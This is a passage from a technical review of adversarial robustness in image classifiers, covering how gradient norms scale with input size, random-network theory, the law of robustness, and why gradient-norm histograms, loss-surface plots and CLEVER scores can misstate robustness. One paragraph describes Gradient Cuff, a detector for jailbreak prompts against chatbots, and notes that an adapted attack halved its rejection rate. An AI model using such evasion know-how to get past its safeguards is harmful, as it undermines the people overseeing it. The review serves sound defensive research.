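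Enlarging images by copying pixels doesn't force the L1 norm of a network's input gradient to grow, but ordinary training doesn't find the solution in which it stays the same. Suppose images are enlarged from 32 to 256 pixels per side, so that each original pixel has 64 copies. A network could average each block of copies and pass the result to a classifier for the original images. The gradient with respect to each copy would then be 1/64 of the gradient with respect to the original pixel, and adding up the absolute values over all the copies would give the original L1 norm.

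The attack budget in this experiment was only 0.08% of the pixel range, about a fifth of the smallest step in an 8-bit image and about 39 times smaller than the common limit of 8/255. First-order predictions should be most accurate for such small perturbations, so the experiment is good evidence about gradients but weaker evidence about attacks at the usual budgets.

Copying pixels adds no information, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also built a 12-class dataset of about 80,000 ImageNet photographs, which contain real detail at 256 pixels per side. They shrank these photographs to get the smaller sizes. Vulnerability depended on dimension in much the same way as before. This time, though, PGD training achieved a better balance of accuracy and vulnerability on the full-size photographs than on the shrunken ones, so reducing the resolution is a poor substitute for robust training.

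### Explanations based on the data

Other researchers have attributed the effect of dimension to the data. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues cite Gilmer and colleagues (2018) and Shafahi and colleagues (2019), whose results assume that the data spread out evenly in many dimensions, for example over concentric spheres. If points lie evenly on a single sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, each coordinate has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{3072} \approx 0.018$, so a classifier that divides the sphere at its equator has about 95% of the points within 0.036 of its boundary. Any other division into equal halves puts at least as many points that close to the boundary, so no classifier that splits the sphere evenly can be robust.

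Simon-Gabriel and colleagues object that photographs aren't like this. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, and more so at higher resolution, so extra pixels should make classification easier. The results on enlarged CIFAR-10 images support their objection, because copying pixels made networks more vulnerable without making the classes harder to separate.

Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, add that people classify images without being fooled by such perturbations. If a robust classifier exists for a task, a theorem that every classifier is vulnerable can't apply to that task, so the vulnerability must come from the networks themselves.

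### Training images and test images

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that gradient norms differed sharply between training and test images. After about 50 passes through the training set, the norms on training images kept falling and no longer depended on image size, even without adversarial training. On test images, the norms rose with further training and still scaled with $\sqrt d$. The researchers suggest that, away from the training images, networks tend to revert to the gradients they had at initialisation.

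Part of the gap probably comes from the network's confidence. If a ten-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 and divides the rest equally, the calculation that gave $0.95/\sqrt d$ before training gives about $0.01/\sqrt d$, even though the logits are just as steep. Networks become very confident on their training images, but they are sometimes confidently wrong on new images, and the loss gradient stays large on those.

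Confidence can't be the full explanation, because vulnerability on test images also rose late in training, and vulnerability is measured by changes of label, which don't depend on the scale of the logits. On the largest images, with little or no adversarial training, the test loss began to climb after roughly 40 to 50 passes through the training data, and vulnerability rose with it, while ordinary test error continued to fall. Stopping at the lowest test loss gave a less vulnerable but slightly less accurate network.

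### Random networks are nearly linear

If networks do revert to their initial gradients away from the training data, the robustness of a random network matters. For a linear function $f(x) = w \cdot x$ with $w$ pointing in a random direction, the output has a typical size of $\|w\|_2\|x\|_2/\sqrt d$. The gradient norm is $\|w\|_2$, so the decision boundary is typically about $\|x\|_2/\sqrt d$ away from $x$. This distance is 1.8% of the image's norm for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.26% for a 224-by-224 colour image.

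Daniely and Schacham proved a similar result for random ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. For an input of norm $\sqrt d$, they showed that the output is at most about $\sqrt{\log d}$, while the gradient norm stays above a constant throughout a ball around the input. Following the gradient for a distance of order $\sqrt{\log d}$ must therefore flip the sign of the output. The bound over the whole ball rules out the gradient becoming too small along the way, which arguments that rely on the gradient at one point cannot do.

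Later work removed most of the restrictions on architecture. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) showed that one step of length about $\|x\|_2/\sqrt d$ is enough to find an adversarial example in two-layer networks. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended this to any fixed depth by proving that the gradient hardly changes within the relevant distance, so the network is almost linear there. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) did the same for convolutional networks with smooth versions of ReLU.

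These theorems apply more to limiting cases than to real networks. The proof by Bartlett and colleagues requires every layer to be wider than $(\log w_{\max})^{240L}$, where $w_{\max}$ is the width of the widest layer and $L$ is the number of hidden layers. No real network satisfies this condition. They also prove that a random ReLU network becomes nearly constant if its depth grows fast enough with $d$, and a constant function has no adversarial examples.

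A random network's gradient at one input also says a lot about its slope elsewhere. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, studied the global Lipschitz constant of wide random networks with $L$ hidden layers and no constant terms. Compared with the theory of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, their weights are smaller in the first layer but larger in the last. The net effect is to make every slope larger by a factor of order $\sqrt d$, so dividing by $\sqrt d$ puts the two on the same scale. The constant for L-infinity attacks is then

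$$\text{about } \sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{\ln(eL)} ,$$

up to a fixed factor. The gradient at a typical input already has an L1 norm of about $\sqrt d$, so the steepest slope anywhere exceeds it only by a factor of order $\sqrt{\ln(eL)}$, which is 1.8 for ten hidden layers and 2.4 for a hundred. Before training, then, a wide network of this kind has little room to hide a steep region behind a small gradient.

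### What initialisation can explain about trained networks

Input gradients are large by default because they are already large at initialisation. An architecture designed to carry signals through many layers starts with an L1 gradient norm of about $\sqrt d$, and the experiments on enlarged images show that this growth with $d$ persists on test images after ordinary training.

Results about randomly initialized networks can't show how robust a particular trained network is. Two copies of a network with the same initial weights can end up with very different gradients if one gets ordinary training and the other gets PGD training. The results also don't show that a trained network stays nearly linear, a question that Bartlett and colleagues leave open. Training can flatten the loss at the images but leave it steep a short distance away, in which case the gradient at an image would no longer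 be closely tied to the global Lipschitz constant.

This line of work offers little direct evidence on trained networks. Daniely and Schacham trained networks of two to eight layers to separate even from odd MNIST digits, with every image scaled to norm 28 so that the random-network estimate $\|x\|_2/\sqrt d$ is exactly 1. For most of 1,000 images, they found an adversarial example at a distance of a few units. This distance has the same order of magnitude as the estimate, although the trained networks were somewhat harder to fool than estimated.

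### The law of robustness

A different argument covers trained networks directly, because it applies to every function that fits the training data, however someone found it. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider $n$ training examples with $d$ input values each, and a model with $P$ parameters. They make three assumptions:

- The model's output changes smoothly with its parameters, which are not astronomically large.
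- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that any function with a small Lipschitz constant is close to its average value on nearly all inputs. Gaussian data and points spread evenly on a sphere have this property, and the law also covers mixtures of such distributions.
- The labels contain noise, with average variance $\sigma^2$.

On new data, no function can achieve a mean squared error below $\sigma^2$. A training error of $\sigma^2 - \eta$, for some positive $\eta$, therefore means that the model has memorised part of the noise. Bubeck and Sellke prove that, with high probability, any such model $f$ has an L2 Lipschitz constant of at least

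$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \frac{\eta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{P}} ,$$

up to logarithmic factors. With as many parameters as examples, the constant must be of order $\sqrt d$. Keeping it at order 1 takes about $nd$ parameters, which is $d$ times as many.

Suppose each label is randomly $+1$ or $-1$. By isoperimetry, a fixed function with Lipschitz constant $K$ can't be near $+1$ on many inputs and near $-1$ on many others, so the probability that it fits all $n$ examples is at most about $e^{-nd/K^2}$. A model with $P$ parameters behaves like a collection of roughly $e^P$ distinct functions, so the probability that any of them fits is at most about $e^{P - nd/K^2}$. This bound is tiny unless $K^2$ is at least about $nd/P$.

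The law concerns only the steepest slope anywhere, not typical gradients. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit the noisy data while its average squared gradient norm is exponentially small. For example, it could be constant except for a narrow bump around each training input. New inputs would almost never land on a bump, so a histogram of gradient norms over a test set would be concentrated at zero despite the steep slopes near the training inputs.

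Bubeck and Sellke also compared the law with experiments on MNIST, though they call the comparison highly speculative. They guessed that the dataset's 60,000 images have an effective dimension between 15 and 150, in which case the law requires one to ten million parameters. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about three million. The predicted and observed ranges overlap, but the law concerns L2 slopes and training error, whereas Mądry and colleagues measured L-infinity robustness on test images.

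Having enough parameters doesn't guarantee robustness. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) cites a 2023 result by Bombari and colleagues that random-feature models, which train only their last layer, stay fragile at any size. It also extends the law to weaker assumptions about the data, for instance by allowing examples to depend on one another. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves the original two-layer version, up to one logarithmic factor, with no limit on the size of the weights.

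How the law relates to robust generalisation (robustness on new data) was an open problem in 2021. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) approaches it with an inequality. Suppose a function has Lipschitz constant $K$ and a mean squared training error of $\sigma^2 - \eta$. An L2 attacker with budget $\rho$ can move each output by at most $K\rho$, so the training error under attack is at most $(\sqrt{\sigma^2 - \eta} + K\rho)^2$. On new data, the error under attack is at least $\sigma^2$. If $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, the training error is 0.04 and $K\rho = 0.1$, the error under attack is at most 0.09 on the training data and at least 0.25 on new data. A smooth function that memorises noise can therefore look much more robust on the training data than it is on new data. However, the gap in this example comes from the noise and would exist without an attacker.

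More and colleagues use this gap to derive a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of order $n^{1/d}$, which matches an earlier bound for arbitrary data in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022). For MNIST, $60{,}000^{1/784}$ is about 1.01, so the bound hardly grows with the amount of data. For functions with low error, the bound also depends on the attack budget. They ran no experiments and say their theory still needs them.

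von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, did test trained classifiers. Since rescaling the logits changes their Lipschitz constant without changing any decision, they replaced it with the average distance to the decision boundary. They proved that a classifier that fits noisy data with $P \approx n$ has an average distance of at most order $1/\sqrt d$, the same scaling as in random networks, and that a distance of order 1 again takes about $nd$ parameters. They then trained fully connected networks with 128 to 2,048 neurons per layer on MNIST and CIFAR-10, to at least 99% training accuracy. The average distance increased with width before levelling off. They measured it with attacks of increasing size, which can miss closer adversarial examples, and their CIFAR-10 networks classified only about half of the test images correctly.

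## Gradient-norm histograms as evidence of a smoother loss

A gradient-norm histogram shows how steep a trained classifier is at ordinary images, which a bound on its steepest slope anywhere does not. If a defended network's histogram lies to the left of an undefended one's, researchers usually conclude that the defence has smoothed the loss.

### Building the histogram

To make a gradient-norm histogram, a researcher computes the norm of the input gradient at each image, which takes one forward and one backward pass, and counts how many norms fall into each bin. This takes about as much computation as an FGSM attack. A ten-step PGD attack takes ten times as many passes and AutoAttack far more, so a histogram is an attractive substitute for an attack.

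The position of the bars depends on several choices, including the loss. Most researchers use cross-entropy, whose gradient shrinks as the network becomes confident, even if the logits change steeply with the input. The software can also shift the bars, because averaging the loss over a batch of 100 images divides each image's gradient by 100.

The natural norm to use is the dual of the attack norm, which is L1 for L-infinity attacks. For a 224-by-224 colour image, the L1 norm of a gradient can be up to 388 times its L2 norm. The norm also depends on the scale of the pixel values. A gradient with a norm of 1,000 for pixel values between 0 and 1 has a norm of only 3.9 if the values run from 0 to 255, because one unit is then a much smaller change. Many ImageNet classifiers also standardise their inputs by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation of about 0.225. With respect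 to the standardised values, the same gradient has a norm of 225. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) allows for this by dividing the attack budget by 0.225 before multiplying it by the gradient norm.

Comparing two networks' gradient-norm histograms requires using the same images for both, preferably test images, because Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that during training the norms keep falling on training images but rise on test images.

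Finally, the histogram's appearance depends on whether the norm axis is linear or logarithmic. Gradient norms often range over several powers of ten, and on a linear axis a few huge values leave nearly all the images in the first bar. On a logarithmic axis, dividing every norm by 100 shifts the histogram two powers of ten to the left without changing its shape. Bins of equal width on a logarithmic axis also cover wider ranges at larger norms, so a long, thin tail on a linear axis may appear as a second peak on a logarithmic one.

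### Reading a shift to the left

The first-order formula predicts that the average loss over a test set will rise by the attack budget times the mean dual norm of the input gradient. If the histogram of these norms shifts left, the predicted rise is smaller. This prediction is reliable for small enough attacks.

Robust accuracy is harder to predict, because a rise in loss changes the predicted label only if the image was close enough to the decision boundary. Two networks with the same histogram can therefore differ in robust accuracy, even if the first-order formula is exact for both.

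### Standard and adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured L1 gradient norms on 10,000 ImageNet validation images for six public networks. These were standard and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and of two sizes of Swin, a transformer that processes an image as a grid of patches. The attacks were ten-step PGD and AutoAttack, with an L-infinity budget of 4/255. The last two columns below split the mean norm by whether the network still classified the image correctly after the PGD attack.

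| Network | Training | Accuracy (%) | PGD accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) | Mean L1 norm | Mean where PGD failed | Mean where PGD succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Standard | 76.35 | 0.25 | 0 | 3,013 | 0.030 | 3,021 |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 63.99 | 39.98 | 34.96 | 56.82 | 11.78 | 86.82 |
| Swin-B | Standard | 84.84 | 2.77 | 0 | 3,892 | 546 | 3,983 |
| Swin-B | Adversarial | 76.86 | 59.25 | 56.16 | 37.42 | 10.96 | 75.90 |
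| Swin-L | Standard | 86.13 | 2.07 | 0 | 2,408 | 285.9 | 2,453 |
| Swin-L | Adversarial | 78.53 | 61.33 | 59.56 | 33.73 | 7.08 | 75.64 |

The adversarially trained networks have mean gradient norms 53 to 104 times smaller than their standard counterparts. For Swin-B, with pixel values between 0 and 1, the first-order formula gives an average increase in loss of 61 for the standard network and 0.59 for the adversarially trained one. The 61 is too large to take literally, since a network that gave all 1,000 classes equal probability would have a loss of only 6.9. Still, the gap is wide enough to tell the two kinds of network apart without running an attack.

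Comparisons within each group are less clear. Among the three adversarially trained networks, those with a lower mean norm have higher robust accuracy, but three is a small sample, and the networks also differ in architecture and ordinary accuracy. The standard networks have mean norms from 2,408 to 3,892, but all have zero robust accuracy. A smaller perturbation budget might have shown differences between them.

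Within each network, the mean norm is much lower for the images on which PGD failed, but part of this difference is unrelated to the attack. For the adversarially trained Swin-B, the group means are 10.96 where PGD failed and 75.90 where it succeeded. The "succeeded" group must contain 40.75% of the images to give the overall mean of 37.42. The network misclassified 23.14% of all images before the attack, so these make up more than half of that group. The difference between the two means is therefore largely a difference between images the network classifies correctly and images it doesn't.

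No single gradient-norm threshold separates the images that networks classify correctly under PGD from those they misclassify. The adversarially trained Swin-B has a mean norm of 75.90 on the images it misclassifies under PGD, while the standard Swin-B has a mean norm of 546 on the images it still classifies correctly.

The standard ResNet-50 shows most clearly that an image can have a small gradient norm and still be vulnerable. PGD failed on 25 of the 10,000 images, and their mean norm was 0.030, about 400 times smaller than the mean for the images that survived PGD on the adversarially trained ResNet-50. The first-order formula predicts that an attack would raise the loss at these 25 images by about 0.0005, or 0.002 if the norms refer to standardised pixels. A wrong answer requires a loss of at least 0.69, so by this estimate the images look safe, but AutoAttack fooled the network on all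 of them.

Sorting images by the outcome of a gradient-based attack may have produced this result. PGD follows the input gradient, so the images on which it fails are likely to include those where the gradient was not useful. AutoAttack also broke every image that survived PGD on the two standard Swins. For these three networks, then, the "PGD failed" column describes the failures of one attack. The column is more trustworthy for the adversarially trained Swin-B, where AutoAttack broke only about one in 19 of the images that survived PGD.

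### Two peaks and the misclassified images

A mean can't show the shape of a distribution, so Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also plotted histograms of the L1 norm for two robust Swin networks, one trained adversarially and the other trained with a gradient-norm penalty on unaltered images. The histogram had two peaks for the adversarially trained network and one for the penalised network.

Most of the difference came from images that the networks misclassified without any attack. On these images, the adversarially trained network's gradient norms were mostly large, whereas many of the penalised network's were small.

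The formula for the cross-entropy gradient suggests why misclassified images can form their own peak. The weights in the formula are the probabilities of the wrong classes. They add up to 0.1 if the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, and to 0.95 if it misclassifies the image and gives the correct class only 0.05. If the logits were equally steep at both images, the gradient would be about 9.5 times as large at the misclassified one.

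The network whose histogram had one peak and more small norms at misclassified images was less robust, with a robust accuracy of 52.5% under AutoAttack, compared with 56.1% for adversarial training. A small gradient at a misclassified image shifts the histogram to the left but does not raise robust accuracy, because the image already counts as a failure.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also plotted the individual entries of the two networks' gradients for 1,000 images. The adversarially trained network had more entries very close to zero, nearly all of them in the green colour channel, but its mean entry was slightly larger, so whether its gradients count as smaller depends on the measure. When the researchers penalised the green channel twice as heavily, both ordinary and robust accuracy fell slightly.

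### Histograms in support of new defences

Some researchers use a left shift in the histogram as direct evidence that a defence works. In *Advancing Adversarial Training by Injecting Booster Signal*, Lee, Yu and Ro (2023) surround each image with a border of extra pixels, five pixels wide for CIFAR-10, and choose the border's values to help the network classify the image. In a first experiment, they kept the network fixed and fitted a separate border to each image, using its true label. The histogram of L2 gradient norms moved left on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 64-by-64 photographs. They concluded that the border could make an image robust.

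This conclusion doesn't follow, because fitting the border raises the probability of the correct class, which shrinks the gradient even if the logits remain just as steep. The histogram would move left even if the decision boundary had not moved further away.

The method also needs the true label, which is unknown for a new image. Lee and colleagues therefore fitted one border for all images, alternating this with adversarial training of the network. The histogram again shifted toward smaller gradient norms, but accuracy under attack is better evidence. For a WideResNet-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10 with the method of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 47.9% to 52.3%. The jointly trained network scored 47.0% without the border, so the gain came from the border, not the extra training. On the smaller ResNet-18, the gain was only 1.2 percentage points.

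A gradient-norm histogram can also shift left under a defence that hardly works. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers by reinforcement learning, in which the network picks a class partly at random and receives a reward if it is right. For a six-layer network on CIFAR-10, the mean L2 gradient norm was 1.95, compared with 2.16 after ordinary training. Accuracy under PGD rose from 5% to 56%.

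Other attacks showed almost no improvement. Under AutoAttack's cross-entropy version of PGD, accuracy rose only from 15.4% to 16.7%, and under Square Attack from 11.6% to 12.0%. Adversarial examples made on the ordinary network reduced the new one's accuracy to 8.3%. Zou and colleagues conclude that their training disrupts the search for adversarial examples without removing them. A 10% drop in the mean norm was unlikely to explain an elevenfold rise in robust accuracy, and this mismatch alone was reason to doubt the PGD result.

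### Sorting inputs within one network

Gradient norms can also rank images for a single network. In *The Easy Path to Robustness*, Ramesh, Roy and colleagues (2025) save a network after each pass through the training data and average each image's L2 gradient norm over the saved versions. Images with low averages tend to be typical of their class, while those with high averages may be unusual or mislabeled.

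Ramesh and colleagues attacked an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 20-step PGD and found that images with higher averages were easier to fool. On the training set, robust accuracy fell roughly linearly from the images with the lowest averages to those with the highest. Images that the network already misclassified probably account for some of the decline on the test set, but they are unlikely to explain the training-set trend because a network of this kind usually fits nearly all its training images. The attack budget was 8/2550, a tenth of the common limit of 8/255 and less than one step in an 8-bit image. First-order predictions should work well at that size, so the result doesn't show how well the averages would predict vulnerability at 8/255.

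The EasyCore method trains only on the images with the lowest averages. With 60% of CIFAR-10, its robust accuracy was 56.1% at the same small budget, compared with 49.5% for a random 60%, but ordinary accuracy fell from 93.3% to 89.6%. With 20% of the data, a random subset produced the more robust model.

The norms in these histograms are normalised, so the horizontal axis shows relative sizes, and a peak can move right even when every norm falls. This could explain why adversarial training moved the peak of the average norms to the right on CIFAR-100, which seems to contradict the ImageNet results. Suppose three images have norms of 1, 2 and 100 after standard training, and 0.1, 0.2 and 1 after adversarial training. Every norm has fallen at least tenfold. Dividing each set by its largest value gives 0.01, 0.02 and 1 for standard training, and 0.1, 0.2 and 1 for adversarial training. The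 two smaller values have moved right because the largest norm fell the most.

A normalised histogram can therefore show how evenly gradient size is spread over the images, but not whether the loss has become flatter. Ramesh and colleagues link the rightward shift to the features the network learns. In the layer before the logits, 12 directions accounted for 95% of the variation after standard training, compared with 143 after adversarial training.

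*Gradient Cuff* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2024) uses gradient norms to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a chatbot's training to refuse harmful requests. It defines the refusal loss of a prompt as the probability that the model does not refuse it, and estimates the gradient of this loss by shifting the prompt's numerical representation in random directions and sampling new answers. Malicious prompts tend to have larger norms than harmless ones. On the model Vicuna-7B, adding a norm threshold to a simpler check raised the average share of jailbreaks rejected from 29.6% to 74.3%, and the share of harmless prompts rejected from 0.8% to 3.4%. When Hu and colleagues adapted one of the attacks to the defence, the rejection rate for that attack fell from 69.4% to 35.6%. The paper's histograms compare prompts within one model, so they can't be used to judge whether a model with smaller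 gradients is harder to attack.

### Loss-surface plots

Researchers often print a plot of the loss surface beside a gradient-norm histogram. They choose two directions in the space of images, move one image step by step along both, and plot the loss as height. The plot covers a small neighbourhood of the image, while a gradient describes the loss at only one point. However, researchers usually plot only one image or a handful, and the shape of the surface depends heavily on the two directions they choose.

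Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *DRIFT*, chose both directions at random. Their defence passes each image through a small filter, picked at random from a set, before it reaches an ImageNet classifier. They plotted the loss on a 41-by-41 grid, averaged over 128 draws of the filters, and found a smooth, nearly flat surface on which the loss varied by only about 0.00004 to 0.00005. They took this as a sign that the defence does not rely on gradient masking.

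The slope of the loss along a random direction is typically $\sqrt d$ times smaller than along the gradient, or about 388 times smaller for a 224-by-224 colour image. Guesmi and Shafique measured a median L2 gradient norm of 1.67 with the defence on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that usually takes images of this size. The typical slope along a random direction is then 0.0043. Each axis of the plot runs from $-3/255$ to $3/255$, a length of 0.024, so the loss should change by about 0.0001 along it, compared with 0.039 over the same length in the direction of the gradient.

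A completely fragile network would look nearly as flat on this kind of plot. The standard Swin that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used for their L2 measurements had a mean gradient norm of 28.7 and a robust accuracy of zero. Its loss would typically change by 0.002 along each axis, or by 0.008 if the norm refers to standardised pixels. The plot's edges are also only an L2 distance of 0.012 from the image, whereas an attacker who shifts every pixel value by 4/255 moves the image by 6.1, about 500 times as far.

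Guesmi and Shafique also compared the slope predicted by the gradient along random directions with the slope calculated from pairs of nearby loss values. The median disagreement was between 0.005 and 0.008, which they considered small. But the typical slope is only about 0.004, so this test could hardly distinguish a correct gradient from a wrong one.

The attack results are more informative. Because the filter changes at random, an attack is stronger when it averages the gradient over several draws of the filter. On ViT-B/16 with a budget of 4/255, robust accuracy was 57.6% when the attack averaged 5 draws per step, 44.4% with 10, and 38.6% with 20. The smooth surface did not show how far the 5-draw figure was from the worst case.

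A plot of the loss surface is more informative when one axis points in a direction that an attacker would use. In *CAT* (2020), that axis follows the sign of the input gradient. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), it follows the worst perturbation found by a 40-step PGD attack. The other axis in both papers shifts every pixel value up or down at random. The PGD direction is better when the gradient at the image is misleading, because PGD recomputes the gradient at each step. Both kinds of plot can only show directions that somebody has already found, so *CAT* claims too much when it calls a smoother surface "another strong evidence" of robustness.

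Smoothness and flatness are also different properties. A linear classifier's logits form smooth planes however steep they are, and steep planes can put the decision boundary very close to an image. *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (Eustratiadis, 2022) plots the surfaces of nine top-scoring defences on RobustBench as examples of smooth landscapes and contrasts them with the noisy surfaces of defences that obscure their gradients. Smoothness is therefore weak evidence of robustness, although a jagged surface is a good reason to suspect gradient masking.

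### What a histogram has to report

A reader can interpret a gradient-norm histogram only if its caption gives the loss, the norm, the pixel units, the set of images and the type of axis, and says whether the values are normalised. A claim about robustness also needs the robust accuracy of the same networks on the same images, measured under a stated attack and budget.

The mean gradient norm alone can rank two networks' vulnerability incorrectly. Consider two binary classifiers that each have a loss of 0.19 on all of 100 images, so that an attacker must raise the loss by about 0.5 to change a label. With an L-infinity budget of 4/255 and an exactly linear loss, this requires an L1 gradient norm of about 32. If the first network has a norm of 1 on 99 images and 10,000 on the last, its mean is about 101, but the attacker can change only one label. If the second has a norm of 50 on every image,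 its mean is 50, but the attacker can change all 100 labels. The mean is the right summary for the average rise in loss, but the number of errors depends on how many images have norms above the threshold needed to change their labels.

Measured gradient norms can have a long upper tail. The standard Swin's L2 gradient norms had a mean of 28.7 and a standard deviation of 93.8. Since norms can't be negative, a spread that large means a minority of images had very large values. *Towards Understanding the Regularization of Adversarial Robustness on Neural Networks* (2020) measured the rise in loss under attack directly and found a similarly wide spread. The average rise fell as networks became more robust, but the standard deviation was comparable to the mean.

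Networks with the same mean gradient norm can also differ in spread and robustness. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found a mean L2 norm of 0.31 both for an adversarially trained Swin and for one trained with a gradient-norm penalty. The adversarially trained network had a standard deviation of 0.44 and a robust accuracy of 56.2%, compared with 0.67 and 51.6% for the other. One pair of networks can't establish that a wider spread goes with lower robustness, but it is a good reason to report the median and upper percentiles beside the mean, as Guesmi and Shafique do.

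Correctly and incorrectly classified images need separate histograms because accuracy affects the combined one. If a network's gradient norms average 10 on images it classifies correctly and 80 on images it misclassifies, the overall mean is 27.5 at 75% accuracy and 20.5 at 85%. The mean falls only because the network makes fewer mistakes. The average norm within each group is unchanged, but the lower overall mean could be mistaken for evidence of a smoother loss.

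## Lipschitz estimates compared with measured robustness

A histogram of input-gradient norms covers only the images themselves. The margin guarantee depends on the local Lipschitz constant, which covers the whole ball around each image. Computing this constant exactly is too hard for a large network, so researchers sample gradients, derive bounds from the weights, or search for the steepest slope. Sampling and searching tend to underestimate the constant, which makes a network look more robust than it is. A valid upper bound is often far too large, which makes the network look less robust than it is.

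### CLEVER

The largest of many randomly sampled gradients will usually be smaller than the true maximum, because the samples are unlikely to include the steepest point. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, tried to correct for this with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in random samples. Their score, CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness), estimates how far an attacker must move an image to change its predicted class $c$ to a chosen class $j$. They calculated it as follows:

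1. Take the gap between the two logits, $g(x) = z_c(x) - z_j(x)$.
2. Pick 1,024 random points in a ball around the image and compute the dual norm of $\nabla g$ at each one.
3. Keep only the largest of these norms. Repeat for 500 batches to get 500 maxima.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. Its upper endpoint $a$ is the estimate of the local Lipschitz constant.
5. Divide $g$ at the image by $a$. If the result is larger than the ball's radius, use the radius instead.

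For an attacker who will accept any wrong class, the score is the smallest one over all the wrong classes.

The reverse Weibull distribution gives the probability that a batch maximum is at most $y$ as

$$G(y) = \exp\left\{-\left(\frac{a-y}{b}\right)^{c_W}\right\} \quad \text{for } y < a,$$

and as 1 above $a$. The numbers $b$ and $c_W$ control its width and shape. A classical theorem states that if the maxima of ever larger batches, suitably rescaled, settle into a distribution, it must belong to one of three families. The reverse Weibull is the one with a finite upper limit, which suits a gradient norm that cannot exceed the Lipschitz constant. If the largest sampled norm is 9.6, the fitted endpoint is 10 and the gap between the logits is 2, the score is 0.20 instead of 0.21.

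For every network, a standard test found no significant departure from the fitted curve on at least 93% of images. But a good fit only shows that the curve describes the sampled maxima. If a steep region fills a tiny part of the ball, the samples will miss it and the fitted endpoint won't reflect it.

In high dimensions, sampling from a ball also yields points that nearly all lie close to its surface. Weng and colleagues used a radius of 5, and in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, 99% of the points in an L2 ball of that radius lie more than 4.99 from its centre. Yet Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's attack (CW), which looks for the smallest change that succeeds, fooled their ordinary convolutional network at an average distance of 0.195. Nearly all the samples were therefore taken at images much noisier than the attack needed.

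A successful attack can check a CLEVER score. If the attack reaches class $j$ at distance $D$, the gap has fallen from $g(x)$ to zero over that distance, so the local constant must be at least $g(x)/D$. A score above $D$ therefore proves that the estimated constant was too small. In tests of ImageNet networks with the L2 CW attack, this happened for at most 4% of images on MobileNet and ResNet-50, and for 15% to 25% on Inception-v3, depending on the target class.

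Some smaller networks had average scores that were too high. For a CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer and the second most likely class as the target, the average score was 0.599 and the average attack distance was 0.262, so the estimated constant was less than half the true one for at least one image. CLEVER was still much better than an older method based on slopes between pairs of sampled points. On the convolutional CIFAR-10 network with random target classes, the older method gave an average of 2.50 and CLEVER 0.146, while the attack succeeded at 0.372. The line between two random points is nearly perpendicular to the gradient, so the slope along it is much smaller than the gradient norm.

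### The dispute over CLEVER

Ian Goodfellow objected, in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample places a staircase function in front of an ordinary, fragile network:

$$h(x) = \frac{\lceil cx \rceil}{c}.$$

Setting $c = 255$ rounds every pixel value up to a multiple of 1/255, which barely affects the network's predictions because 8-bit images already use those values. A random point lies on a flat step of the rounding function with probability one, so every gradient that CLEVER samples is zero and the network appears constant. An attacker who changes pixel values by multiples of 1/255 can still fool the network as easily as before.

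A staircase function has jumps, so it violates CLEVER's assumption that the function is Lipschitz. Goodfellow therefore replaced the jumps with steep ramps, which make the function Lipschitz. If the ramps are narrow enough, CLEVER's gradient samples will almost certainly miss them.

For images, the ramps must be extremely narrow for CLEVER's sampling to miss them. A run on MNIST samples 512,000 points with 784 pixels each, or about 400 million pixel values. It has a good chance of missing every ramp only if the ramps take up less than about one part in 400 million of each step. For values near 1, that is narrower than the gap between neighbouring single-precision numbers, the usual format for neural networks, so on a computer the ramp would often turn back into a jump.

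Goodfellow's second objection concerns this kind of rounding. He pointed out that a computer stores only a finite number of bits, so any function that changes at all does so in jumps, and CLEVER's assumption never strictly holds. In practice, this matters most for units such as sigmoids, whose output levels off at both ends, because the gradient far along the flat part can round to exactly zero. CLEVER would then give a high score without any warning, and the user could not tell a robust network from a failed measurement.

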